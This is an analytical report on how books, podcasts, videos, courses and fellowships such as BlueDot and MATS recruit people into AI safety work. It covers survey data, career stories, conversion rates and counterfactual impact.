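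How influential 80,000 Hours appears can depend heavily on who runs the survey. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its own users which EA-related resource had most influenced their careers, and 61% chose 80,000 Hours, while 7% chose CEA. In 2023, only 20% of Open Philanthropy's respondents put 80,000 Hours among their top four influences. The two groups were very different, and Open Philanthropy's respondents could name anything, including a partner or a personality trait.

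The 2023 table is also out of date. Bergal says it mostly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022. Only six people named MATS, which was then very new. No podcast or YouTube channel has its own row, although some of the credit for 80,000 Hours may belong to its podcast. Like the surveys of first exposure, the table predates the 2025 increase in spending on video, so it can't show whether videos now influence as many careers as Yudkowsky's essays once did.

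### Who credits books and podcasts

The 2024 EA Survey is more recent and much larger, but its question was less demanding because respondents ticked every source that had been important for getting them involved in EA. Those who ticked at least one source ticked 3.7 on average. 80,000 Hours came first at 59.2%, followed by personal contacts at 45% and GiveWell, the charity evaluator, at 34.2%.

The organisers again checked how much the results depended on who had advertised the survey. When they excluded people who came through 80,000 Hours, its share fell to 53.2%, but it still ranked first. Astral Codex Ten's share fell further, from 25.4% to 16.8%, when they excluded people who came from that blog.

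Respondents also rated their own engagement with EA on a five-point scale. The analysts called those who chose four or five highly engaged and compared them with everyone else:

| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| EA group | 40.5% | 19% |
| A book | 36.1% | 18.3% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |
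| EA Global | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| A podcast | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 20.6% | 31% |

Highly engaged people were about twice as likely as others to credit a book. This could be because books made them more committed, or because committed people read more. Someone who joins a university group because of a friend will probably hear about *The Precipice* there, read it, and later remember it as important. People who have been involved for years also tend to be more engaged than newcomers, and they have had more time to read.

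Part of the gap arises because highly engaged respondents ticked more boxes. Adding up the percentages for the eleven sources where the analysts reported differences between the two groups gives about 3.5 ticks per highly engaged respondent, compared with 2.3 for everyone else. Books made up 10% of the ticks from highly engaged people and 8% of the ticks from the others, a much smaller difference than the original 36% and 18%. For podcasts, the difference reverses, at about 6% and 7%. This adjustment may go too far, because having several influences could itself make people more committed, but it shows that the original gap is weak evidence about books in particular.

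The figure for podcasts may also combine two kinds of listener. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in 2020 and found that less engaged people were more likely than highly engaged people to name podcasts other than the 80,000 Hours one. It reported no such difference for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Interviews made for people considering a new career might well have a different effect from a single episode of a general-interest show.

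Part of the conference gap comes from how the engagement scale was worded. The description of the fourth level gave attending EA Global as an example, so people who had attended had a reason to rate themselves highly. Reading *Doing Good Better*, by contrast, was an example of mild engagement, the second-lowest level.

Less engaged people were more likely than highly engaged people to credit Astral Codex Ten, probably because the blog has many readers with only a passing interest in EA, not because reading it makes people less committed. Similarly, the gap for books doesn't necessarily mean that reading them makes people more committed, because the people who credit a book may have been more committed before they opened it.

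## How particular books, podcasts and videos have recruited people

Surveys count how often people name a book, but career stories can show some of what happened between reading it and taking a job. For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal asked nine people whose work she rates highly how they came to do it and what influenced them most. She admits to some cherry-picking, and her team has funded several of the programmes these people praise, so the stories are much better evidence of how a book can lead to a job than of how often that happens.

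A book appears in five of the nine stories. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, only two of those five people mentioned a book, while all nine named particular people, or a group or programme where they had met them. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, because it also asked about counterfactual influences. Anyone can buy a book, so finding one feels less like a lucky break than getting an invitation from a stranger does, even if the book had more influence.

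### Yudkowsky's essays and novel

Yudkowsky wrote on SL4, a mailing list about AI and other future technologies, before he founded LessWrong. Justin Shovelain began reading him and others there around 2003. Shovelain chose university courses in computer science, mathematics and physics because he thought they would help him reduce existential risk. He started a PhD, then contacted the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. He joined its fellows programme, dropped the PhD and has worked on AI safety since.

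Probably few readers have gone so directly from reading about AI risk to working on it. It helped that the field was tiny, because a student who wrote to people in it was more or less writing to the authors they had read.

Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR had a slower effect on Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. He read it at 14, and it led him to LessWrong and effective altruism (EA). At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer programme where he picked up ideas about ambition and met people in the community. At Cambridge he made friends in the EA group. Even then he found AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance.

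In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours. He had been trying to decide whether to do AI safety for the rest of his life, and he came away thinking he should just try to find out more. 80,000 Hours also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had never brought himself to approach. In 2020 he nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but did three AI safety internships instead. By his account one was "kind of useless" for impact and another was a mess, but together they convinced him that he could do this job. Anthropic then made him an offer, some seven years after he read the novel.

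Kidd, the co-director of MATS, had also read HPMOR and LessWrong at school, but he didn't expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. During his PhD his worries shifted from climate change to nuclear winter and then, because of Ord's *The Precipice*, to AI. He took an introductory AI safety course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, and got into the MATS pilot. In 2022 he travelled from Australia to Berkeley for a workshop called Icecone, where he met funders and many future colleagues. While still a MATS participant, he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it.

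Kidd credits HPMOR with introducing him to "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person should make sure a problem gets solved and not just do their own part. That could well have made him readier to act once he had found a problem. But the novel didn't lead him to work on AI safety, and neither did the arguments on LessWrong, at least the first time he read them.

### *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*

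During Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university in 2015, someone handed him a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 he started safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and in early 2023 he paused the PhD to join MATS. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its makers' aims, and that nobody was testing for it. He founded Apollo Research to test for it.

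Hobbhahn leaves the book out when he lists what mattered most, so it may not have led directly to the company. He credits people he looked up to, who already took AI safety seriously and nudged him towards it. The grant eased his worries about money and a stable career. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and he also thanks the people who encouraged him to start it and the donors who funded it.

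*Superintelligence* may deserve more credit than Hobbhahn gives it. He spent years on degrees he had chosen with AI safety in mind, so something had set him on that course well before the grant or the fellowship. But anyone who gives the book to a new student is probably willing to talk about it too, and Hobbhahn's account doesn't separate the book's influence from that of the person who gave it to him.

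Alex Turner's story is better evidence that *Superintelligence* can recruit people on its own. He read HPMOR in 2016 and *Superintelligence* in 2017, while doing a PhD in AI. Bostrom's book convinced him that AI risk was a serious problem. Turner worked through the mathematics in MIRI's research guide by himself, sought out safety researchers, and in 2018 won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He then changed his research topic and his supervisor. He was already an AI researcher, so he didn't have to change professions, which may be why a book could have so much effect on him.

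*Superintelligence* also led Stephen Casper, then an undergraduate and a member of his university's EA club, to switch from biology to statistics and machine learning. In one of Bergal's stories, Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, mentions no book, but he learned practical machine learning at Harvard through Casper. If a book recruits one student and that student helps the next three, only the first will name the book. Career stories and surveys miss this indirect influence, which could be large.

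Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. The university had no formal AI safety group yet, but seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and he joined them. He then did a long workshop, a research bootcamp and an internship. He became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team and now works on alignment at OpenAI. When asked what had been most important, he said "It really felt like they believed in me" about the students who had kept telling him to apply for things.

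Wu and Kidd both read *The Precipice*, but it affected them differently. Kidd was already trying to prevent a global catastrophe, and the book changed which one Kidd focused on. For Wu, the book was the first step toward AI safety work, and other people prompted most of the later steps.

### Wait But Why, podcasts and videos

Ondrej Bajgar was studying mathematics when he read *The AI Revolution*, Wait But Why's 2015 posts on superintelligence. They convinced him that AI was enormously important, and he began teaching himself machine learning, though not AI safety. He then worked on text understanding and related problems at IBM Watson. He started to worry only after attending the big AI conferences, when he gradually came to think that the field was moving fast and ignoring the long-term effects. He joined a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and later began a PhD at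 Oxford. The posts discuss extinction at length, so Bajgar presumably read the warning in 2015, but at first he acted on the claim that AI would matter.

No podcast appears in any of Bergal's nine stories. The absence of Sam Harris's show is odd, because many people in the EA Survey first heard of effective altruism there. But nine people are too few to prove anything, and listeners whom Harris introduced to EA may have given to charity or worked on other causes instead. Harris has also interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk, but listeners who took up AI safety after that episode would be hard to find in the EA Survey because its questions are about EA.

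The 80,000 Hours podcast seems most useful to people who are already considering a change. In one episode, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler described how they got into AI safety and advised listeners on doing the same. Nanda says he lacked this kind of practical detail, which *Superintelligence* doesn't supply. However, the podcast's audience is changing. By June 2025, most of its listening and watching time came from YouTube, and 80,000 Hours suspects that viewers there are less engaged than its other listeners.

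Rob Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for years, received $39,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019. Two years later, Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, judged the grant more successful than expected because Miles's audience had grown. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made afterwards averaged 107,000. Sempere added that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was uncertain and hard to measure. The judgment of success was therefore based on views, which a channel can gain without recruiting anyone.

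Evidence about the newest works is thinner. Bergal's list of recent popular works includes *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the race to build advanced AI; the scenario *AI 2027*; the 80,000 Hours video channel AI in Context; and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. She gives no recruitment figures for any of them. 80,000 Hours says one aim of its videos is to cause career changes, but when it published its review in 2025, it had not decided how to measure the programme.

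It may also be too soon to see career changes from 80,000 Hours' July 2025 film about *AI 2027*. In a review of its marketing, 80,000 Hours reported that people who change their career plans because of it do so, on average, about two years after first hearing of it. Someone who discovered 80,000 Hours through the film would therefore typically change plans in the summer of 2027.

Aric Floyd, who presents that film, did not come to AI safety through a video. He found GiveWell by searching for the most effective charities, and a friend later found an online student conference that led him to the EA community. The leaders of Stanford's EA group, whom he already knew, asked him to help with community-building at MIT. He left the Icecone workshop persuaded that AI safety was a big deal. Chana Messinger, who had taught with him on a programme for teenagers, hired him for the channel, partly because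 he had acted in film and television. He told Bergal that personal approaches from well-connected people had mattered most.

### Giving books away

Organisations can try to recruit people by giving away books such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, and 80,000 Hours has done this on the largest scale. People who signed up for its newsletter in 2022 could choose a free copy of *The Precipice*, *Doing Good Better* or the organisation's own career guide. It gave away 45,026 books that year, at a cost of about $1 million, followed by 45,459 in 2023 and 32,312 in 2024.

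Little follow-up has been published. 80,000 Hours surveyed recipients, and an early analysis suggested that they had spent at least tens of thousands of hours reading, but this doesn't show whether they changed careers. The closest available figures on careers predate most of the giveaway. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours reported that about one newsletter subscriber in 300 had made a change of plan it counted as significant, and about one in 10,000 had made a change of the most valuable kind. At those rates, the 122,797 books would correspond to about 400 significant changes, including about 12 of the most valuable kind.

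That estimate could easily be too high or too low. People who sign up for a free book are probably less interested than people who sign up for career advice. But the rates covered only changes that had already happened, and some subscribers would have changed later. A staff member also said that the figure was a correlation and that they weren't sure the newsletter had caused the changes. In 2025, 80,000 Hours cut its spending on advertisements and YouTube sponsorships because they weren't attracting promising people cheaply enough, but it kept the free books.

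A much smaller giveaway in New Zealand has better published data. From September 2016, Whittington, Low and Allis gave away 250 copies of *Doing Good Better* for their national EA group, mostly to friends, followers and people at conferences. They told recipients they expected them to read the book and answer a survey, which they sent about two months later. Eighty people replied, of whom 42 had finished the book. Of the 65 who answered a question about careers, 16 said the book had made them reconsider theirs.

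Assuming that nobody who ignored the survey was affected, the 16 people who reconsidered their careers were about 6% of the 250. That would be an excellent return on a book costing 15 New Zealand dollars, but reconsidering a career is much less than changing it, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody could check on the 16 later. *Doing Good Better* is also not mainly about AI. The group went on to give away more than 900 copies, and Low came to suspect that the later copies had less effect than the first ones.

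Another giveaway of the same book, on TikTok, drew 359 requests. Two recipients joined an online EA course and one went to an EA Global conference. The organiser, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, doubted that the book had led them to do so, and thought the giveaway was a worse use of time than their regular job.

Other people chose their readers more carefully. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies of HPMOR to about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads. The manager who backed the grant reasoned that these contestants are unusually able and haven't yet made decisions such as where to attend university, so a book that teaches clear thinking could still change their lives. The manager called the team the weakest part of the case for the grant, having never met its leader, and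 relied on personal observation to judge how HPMOR affects readers.

Critics objected that such a claim needed real evidence. The manager replied that the aim was to help contestants think about the long-term future, not to recruit them into effective altruism, and that it would be wrong to press schoolchildren to join. Even a full record of the contestants' later jobs would therefore only partly show whether the grant worked. The larger of the two events, the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, moved online because of the pandemic. Sempere later reviewed most of the Fund's grants from this period but published individual verdicts on only two, neither of them this one.

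Mikhail Samin ran a separate and much bigger HPMOR project in Russia, with no money from EA funders. A crowdfunding campaign paid for 21,000 three-volume sets. Most of the sets sent out went to the campaign's backers, but from December 2022 Samin also offered sets to winners of Russian and international olympiads, often with *The Precipice* or Russell's *Human Compatible*. He got contact details for about 1,500 of these students, including more than 60 medallists at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics.

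There was almost no follow-up, because neither Samin nor other Russian speakers in the EA community had time. Someone emailed a few recipients who were still at school about a fellowship for teenagers, and a couple of them got places. Two past medallists disagreed about the plan. One said that reading HPMOR ten years earlier was part of why they moved into AI safety, while the other saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers.

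*What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* (Samin, 2026) reports that over half of those who rated the books gave them ten out of ten. It reports nothing about their careers, and Samin was still asking for ideas about what to do with the readers.

### Why many agree and few act

Rice's *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety* describes the same puzzle among adults. Many people in the rationalist community accept that AI is extremely dangerous but carry on with what they were doing. Some say they would be better at something else, or that the problem looks impossible. Rice was one of these people in 2016 but not by 2019, and can't name what changed.

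Part of the explanation may be that popular books reach people who already agree. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* (2015) gave its author's impression that most of the effective altruists they had asked held the ideas before hearing the term. The author also suspected that LessWrong's readers arrived with much of its outlook. Such readers could rate a book ten out of ten and have no reason to change what they do.

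Nadeau and Adam Kaufman, who works at the research group Redwood, both fit this description. At school, Nadeau already believed that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that making it go well was important, but he didn't know anyone was working on it. Kaufman had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed he wouldn't live to see it. Both changed direction after meeting students at Harvard who were planning careers in AI safety. Kaufman says that being around them was "probably necessary" for him to consider such a career seriously. Neither man needed a book to tell him that AI might be dangerous, though one could have told Nadeau that the field existed.

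Other people had practical reasons to hold back. Hobbhahn worried about money until he got a grant, and Nanda wanted to be certain before he tried anything. Embarrassment was another obstacle, since a PhD student could find *Superintelligence* persuasive and still not want to mention it to a supervisor. Until recently, most academics regarded people who worked on existential risk from AI as a fringe group, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article quotes the researcher Naomi Saphra, who compares the suspicion to how one feels about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

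Bergal suggests that courses and events, especially in-person ones with others at a similar stage, get people to seriously consider a career change when they had previously followed the subject with detachment, for instance online. This fits Floyd's account of Icecone, where the organisers spent so much on each guest that he took it as a sign that it was worthwhile for him in particular to think about AI. Kaufman thinks he probably got his job because of a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, in a hot tub at a student retreat.

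Bergal calls her suggestion speculation from anecdotes, and one problem with it is that organisers invite people who already look likely to act. Kidd was helping to run an EA group before he went to Icecone, and Floyd knew the leaders of Stanford's EA group. Perhaps both would have entered the field anyway. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks her friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, though she adds that this led to her first fellowship.

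Nanda's turning point was a call, and Wu remembers being told to apply, so meeting in person may not be the important part, either. In each case, someone who knew the field had picked out one person and suggested a next step. That would explain why a book from a friend could work better than the same book from a website, and why a video with millions of views might leave most of its viewers convinced but not doing anything about it.

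Samin's list of readers would allow a fair test. Someone could invite a random half of the adults on it to a call or a weekend workshop, then check a few years later whether more of the invited half than the uninvited half had gone into AI safety.

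## What share of an audience goes on to courses, fellowships and jobs

Unlike career stories, which come from people who went on to AI safety work, a conversion rate also takes into account the people who stopped earlier. Calculating one means choosing which later stage to count (the numerator), which earlier stage to divide by (the denominator) and how long to allow for people to move between them. It also means choosing whether to count people or something easier to record, such as visits or clicks.

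These choices change the answer even for a small programme with good records. In one year, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which runs a summer fellowship for research on AI and other existential risks, received 631 applications and accepted 31 fellows, or 4.9% of applications. Some people applied in more than one subject, so there were 556 applicants, and 5.6% of them got in. ERA interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 39% of those.

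At MATS, the share who get in varies more with which applicants are counted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Offers went to 15.7% of the 804 who reached the stage of applying to particular mentors, and to two-thirds of the 189 whom mentors then ranked. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* adds that about 26% of the applicants had applied in an earlier round. Someone who gets in on the third attempt accounts for three applications but only one person, so people who are willing to reapply have a better chance of eventually getting in than 5.7% suggests.

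A survey taken too early can miss later results and count announced career changes that never happen. In a comment on Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, Kidd wrote that MATS's most valuable results, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. A survey at three months would miss most of them. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into what it considers high-impact jobs, removed a small number of career changes from its earlier totals because they never happened.

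### From the 80,000 Hours website to a call or a job

80,000 Hours publishes enough figures to calculate several rates for 2024. All the counts below come from 80,000 Hours; the divisions are simple arithmetic.

| What is divided | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advising applications by website visits | 9,444 / 6,610,707 | one per 700 visits |
| Advising calls by applications | 1,317 / 9,444 | one per 7 applications |
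| Advising calls by website visits | 1,317 / 6,610,707 | one per 5,000 visits |
| Known placements by job-board clicks | 142 / 961,519 | one per 6,800 clicks |
| The same, if the true number is three times higher | 426 / 961,519 | one per 2,300 clicks |
| Known placements by vacancies listed | 142 / 5,498 | one per 39 vacancies |

The first row shows one application for advice per 700 visits, but many readers visit more than once, so the rate per person is higher. 80,000 Hours put its audience at over a million people a year in a job advertisement that ran with Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. If exactly a million people had made the 2024 visits, they would have averaged between six and seven visits each, and there would have been one application for every 106 people. With two million people, there would have been one for every 212.

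The podcast may also have prompted some of the applications attributed to the website. Somebody could listen to the podcast for two years, visit the site once to apply, and be recorded as a single visit that led to an application.

The second row depends more on 80,000 Hours' standards and staffing than on its audience. Between 2022 and 2024, applications rose from 5,663 to 9,444, but calls fell slightly, from 1,423 to 1,317, so the ratio of calls to applications dropped from 25% to 14%. 80,000 Hours had become more selective, and it names staffing as the main limit on the service. A video that doubled applications would not have doubled calls, though it might have improved them by giving the advisers more people to choose from.

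Clicks on the job board are an even worse guide to the number of people than visits are, because someone looking for work may open dozens of listings. If each user clicked on 40 vacancies in the year, the 961,519 clicks came from about 24,000 people, and one in 170 of them found a placement that 80,000 Hours knows about. The figure of 40 is invented, and doubling it would double the share of people with a known placement.

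The count of 142 placements is uncertain too. 80,000 Hours thinks its records may miss up to two-thirds of the true number, because people start jobs months after clicking and often don't report them. But "placements" include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs, and in 2024 the board still listed many roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The number of people who found a paid job in AI safety through the board that year could be well below or well above 142.

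80,000 Hours uses a much stricter count for its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements where it thought the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. Counting everyone on its lists whom the employer hired would have given the same number or a higher one. The headhunting and job-board figures therefore don't show which service works better.

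Outreach can also look more successful than it is when success is measured by an easy step, such as signing up for a newsletter. The 80,000 Hours newsletter list doubled from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 at the end of 2024, while the organization was spending heavily on advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The campaign did well by sign-ups alone, but 80,000 Hours later cut back that spending.

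### What employers reported

Employers can report some hires that job-board users don't. For its *Half-year update*, which covers late 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 placements from its job board that it hadn't known about. That is more than its known total for 2024, which supports its view that its records are incomplete. But the update doesn't break down the 181 by year, so they can't be added to the 142 or divided by one year's clicks.

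Of the 91 employers, 45 gave usable answers to a question about their best applicants. People from the job board made up about 20.8% of those employers' top candidates, a large share for a single website. The share across all 91 would be lower if the employers who found the board most useful were also the most likely to answer, and each employer presumably decided for itself who counted as a top candidate.

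The 20.8% is the share of good candidates who came from the job board, not the share of the board's users who became good candidates. If an employer has 25 good candidates, and five of them were among 100 applicants from the board, the board supplied 20% of the good candidates, but only 5% of its applicants were good. If another 100 weak applicants arrive from the board, the first figure stays at 20% while the second falls to 2.5%. Something like this seems to have happened. 80,000 Hours found that employers were getting more low-quality applicants from the board than in 2024, although their median satisfaction with it stayed at 8 out of 10.

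Some of the placements it has recorded are on fellowships such as MATS, so the same person may also be counted in a fellowship's own success rate.

### Where applicants say they came from

BlueDot asked applicants to its March 2024 course on AI alignment how they had heard of it. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that about 51% of applications, and 60% of accepted participants, came through a recommendation. This category included the 80,000 Hours website and advisers (15% of accepted participants) and the YouTube channels Rational Animations and Rob Miles, so some of these "recommendations" came from media.

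BlueDot accepted 63% of the applicants who came from LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% of those from Rational Animations and 14% of those who had clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement. It didn't consider where applicants came from when judging applications, unless they mentioned it in a main answer. Jones suspects that people from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well because they shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had already considered what they might do about it.

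Among the people BlueDot accepted, viewers of Rational Animations had better attendance and a lower dropout rate than participants overall. 45% of them missed no more than one session, compared with 30% of all participants, and 9% dropped out, compared with 17%. Participants from LessWrong were the most likely to finish with a high-quality project (30%, compared with 16% of those from 80,000 Hours). Participants from LinkedIn did worst, as a third dropped out and none submitted a high-quality project, but there were so few of them that one or two better participants would have changed this result.

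A funder can't tell from acceptance rates alone which source supplies the most people. For example, if 200 people apply after watching a video and BlueDot accepts 15% of them, the course gains 30 participants. If 20 people apply through a forum and BlueDot accepts 63%, it gains about 13. To calculate the video's conversion rate, BlueDot would also need to know how many people watched it.

Rates for a single source can also change quickly. BlueDot Impact redesigned its advertising for the next round, in June 2024, and then found that LinkedIn brought better applicants than the other advertising platforms it tried. ERA found that its acceptance rate hardly varied by source, but with 31 fellows divided among several sources, it could have detected only very large differences.

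Even the number of applicants from each source is partly guesswork. If someone clicks on a LinkedIn advertisement but writes on the form that a friend told them about the course, BlueDot credits LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. Tracked links miss people who see an advertisement and apply a week later by another route, and they overcount when someone copies the link and sends it to friends. LinkedIn's own count left out users in the European Economic Area, and Twitter's didn't work at all.

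### What courses and fellowships say about their graduates

BlueDot Impact says on its website that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course", a much higher figure than any of those for 80,000 Hours. Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot does not define an impactful role or give a denominator or method.

These omissions make the 25% figure harder to interpret. Graduates are only the people who finished, so at the March 2024 drop-out rate of 17%, 25% of graduates would be about 21% of those who started. An impactful role could be in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches, and might be a promotion or a part-time project. BlueDot encourages people to take an introductory course and then a specialised one, so if it counts course completions rather than people, someone who finishes both and then gets one job could count as two successes.

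The 25% also looks too high to apply to everyone BlueDot has taught. A quarter of its 10,000+ alumni would be at least 2,500 people, roughly as many as work in AI safety. Thousands of people in the field never took a BlueDot course or already worked in AI safety when they took one, so either "impactful roles" covers much more than AI safety or the 25% comes from a smaller, more successful group. BlueDot has followed up the graduates of its 2022 alignment course more carefully, but it doesn't connect that work to the 25%.

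MATS reports a higher rate for a smaller and more carefully chosen group. In its call for applications in autumn 2025, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. These alumni had completed a full-time research programme, and the cut-off date gives them at least several months to find work. The cut-off also excludes the programme that had just ended, in which 75 of 98 researchers were staying on for a six-month extension. Counting them as employed in AI safety would have made the programme look successful before any of them had left it. A few months later, MATS made the claim without the cut-off date in its call for summer 2026.

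MATS's 2024 survey of people from its first four programmes is the closest published breakdown of such a figure. It found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. Another 29% were doing independent research, which may have been funded by grants, savings or a mix of the two. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years now". Counting independent research as a role raises the result from about half to more than three-quarters.

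The survey was answered by 72 of about 157 MATS alumni (46%), and 56 of those respondents (78%) were working on alignment. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up each person's job, since most of this information is public. If the later 80% comes from that search, non-response is much less of a problem, and the main uncertainty is what MATS counts as work on safety or security.

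In the same survey, 64% of the alumni who had got past a first interview and gave details had accepted a job. Only 54% of respondents had got past a first interview, so the share of all respondents who had accepted a job this way was lower, at about 35% if those who gave no details accepted jobs at the same rate.

MATS's 2025 survey is harder to use because it mostly reached the more successful alumni. The results list all 15 respondents from one cohort as working at an AI safety organisation and 87% of them as working at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap. MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

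Other fellowships publish similar figures with less evidence. LASR Labs claims that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos, a policy fellowship, claims 70%, or 58 of 83 people. Thomas-Walters found the LASR figure only in recruitment posts and the Talos figure only in an appeal for donations. Only two of the 17 programmes in the audit published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. MATS was among the most open. After reading the audit, ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, published an assessment that includes its response rate and an attempt to account for people who didn't reply.

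### Why the rates rise, and why they can't be multiplied

A fraction of a percent of visits to a website lead to applications, while a course reports success for 25% of its graduates and a fellowship reports it for 80%. The rates would rise from one stage to the next even if the course and the fellowship taught nothing, because at each stage the least interested people leave and the programmes reject many of the rest.

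Suppose 10,000 people watch a video. Of these, 100 are determined to work on AI safety, and 40 of those will eventually do so whatever happens. Ten of the other 9,900 will too, so the rate for the whole audience is 0.5%. Now suppose a course that has no effect on anybody enrols 80 of the determined viewers and 120 of the others. About 32 of its 200 students will end up in AI safety. That is 16%, or 32 times the video's rate, even though the course made no difference.

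Programmes don't select perfectly. Across three MATS cohorts, the information in people's applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated them, according to MATS (2026). Having done more kinds of AI safety activity beforehand also barely helped applicants get in. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compared applicants whom mentors ranked with those they didn't. With one applicant picked at random from each group, the ranked applicant would have done more kinds of activity about 52.5% of the time, with ties split evenly, where 50% would mean no relationship. The count treats a weekend event and a year's research alike, so it can't show that courses are useless preparation.

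Applicants' understanding of AI risk mattered more. MATS asked them to put a set of AI risks in order and scored their answers against its own ordering. Among applicants with scores in the top fifth, mentors ranked 15.1%, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. A book or podcast could plausibly teach someone enough to improve that score. But people who already think like MATS may also be more likely to read such books, and the score may have influenced which applicants reached the mentors.

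Multiplying published rates together gives misleading results because each stage changes who is left. Suppose every BlueDot graduate applied to MATS and did as well as the average applicant. Then 5.7% would get an offer, and if 80% of those went on to work in AI safety, the combined rate would be 4.6%, less than a fifth of BlueDot's own figure of 25%. The calculation combines applicants from 2026 with alumni from before 2025, and it assumes that everyone MATS rejects gives up. But when Jones looked up a few people whom BlueDot had rejected, some had since got into AI safety or were seriously trying to.

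Multiplying can also produce an answer that is too high. BlueDot's figure describes people who took its courses earlier, many of whom came on a recommendation, and people who arrive through an advertisement may be much less committed. A funder who uses that figure to predict 250 new workers from a new advertising campaign expected to bring in 1,000 course graduates may therefore predict too many.

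Nobody has published figures that follow viewers all the way to a job, mainly because no organisation has data on every step. People who run a YouTube channel don't know their viewers' names. BlueDot knows what applicants write on a form and an employer knows whom it hired, but several years may pass between the application and the hiring. Even 80,000 Hours, which has a website, a podcast, advisers and a job board, misses many of the people who get jobs. In an August 2026 job advertisement, it said that roughly half the people employers eventually hired for roles where it had searched for candidates were never in its database.

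Linking these records would require permission from the people in them. Kairos, which supports AI safety student groups and other programmes, is building a database called Talent Commons that would hold information about participants and job applicants who consent. If the programmes using it all asked the same question about books, podcasts and videos, researchers could track applicants from each source to their first jobs. The database would still omit people who watched a video and never applied for anything, but researchers would need only a rough count of them to calculate a conversion rate.

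## Who would have come anyway

If nearly all of a programme's alumni work in AI safety, the programme may have recruited them, or it may have picked people who were already on their way. Similarly, a book that hundreds of researchers have read may have brought them into the field, or it may have reached people who would have come anyway. The counterfactual effect on any one recruit is what the programme, book or video changed. AI safety gains a whole career if the recruit would never have come otherwise, two years of work if they would have come two years later, and nothing if they would have taken the same job at the same time.

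### BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course

BlueDot has made the most careful public attempt to tell these cases apart. Its 2022 course on AI alignment drew 450 applications, led to 342 offers and cost £440 per student. In early 2024, staff checked every participant's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent a survey. They compared the results with what participants had written in their applications.

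| Participants | Number | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Working about full-time on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Already working on AI safety when accepted | 18 | 5% |
| Increase since the course began | 105 | 31% |
| Of the increase, people who had wanted such a career | 85 | 25% |
| Of the increase, people who had shown no interest in one | 20 | 6% |

The top row is BlueDot's headline figure, which it gives as 37%. The bottom row is its estimate of how many people would not be in AI safety without the course.

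The 20 had written on their application forms that they intended to do something else, or had done no career planning. BlueDot compared those plans with their later careers and survey answers, and concluded that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety if they hadn't taken the course. But by the end of its write-up, BlueDot counts all 20. If "most" means only 11, the smallest possible majority, the share falls to about 3%.

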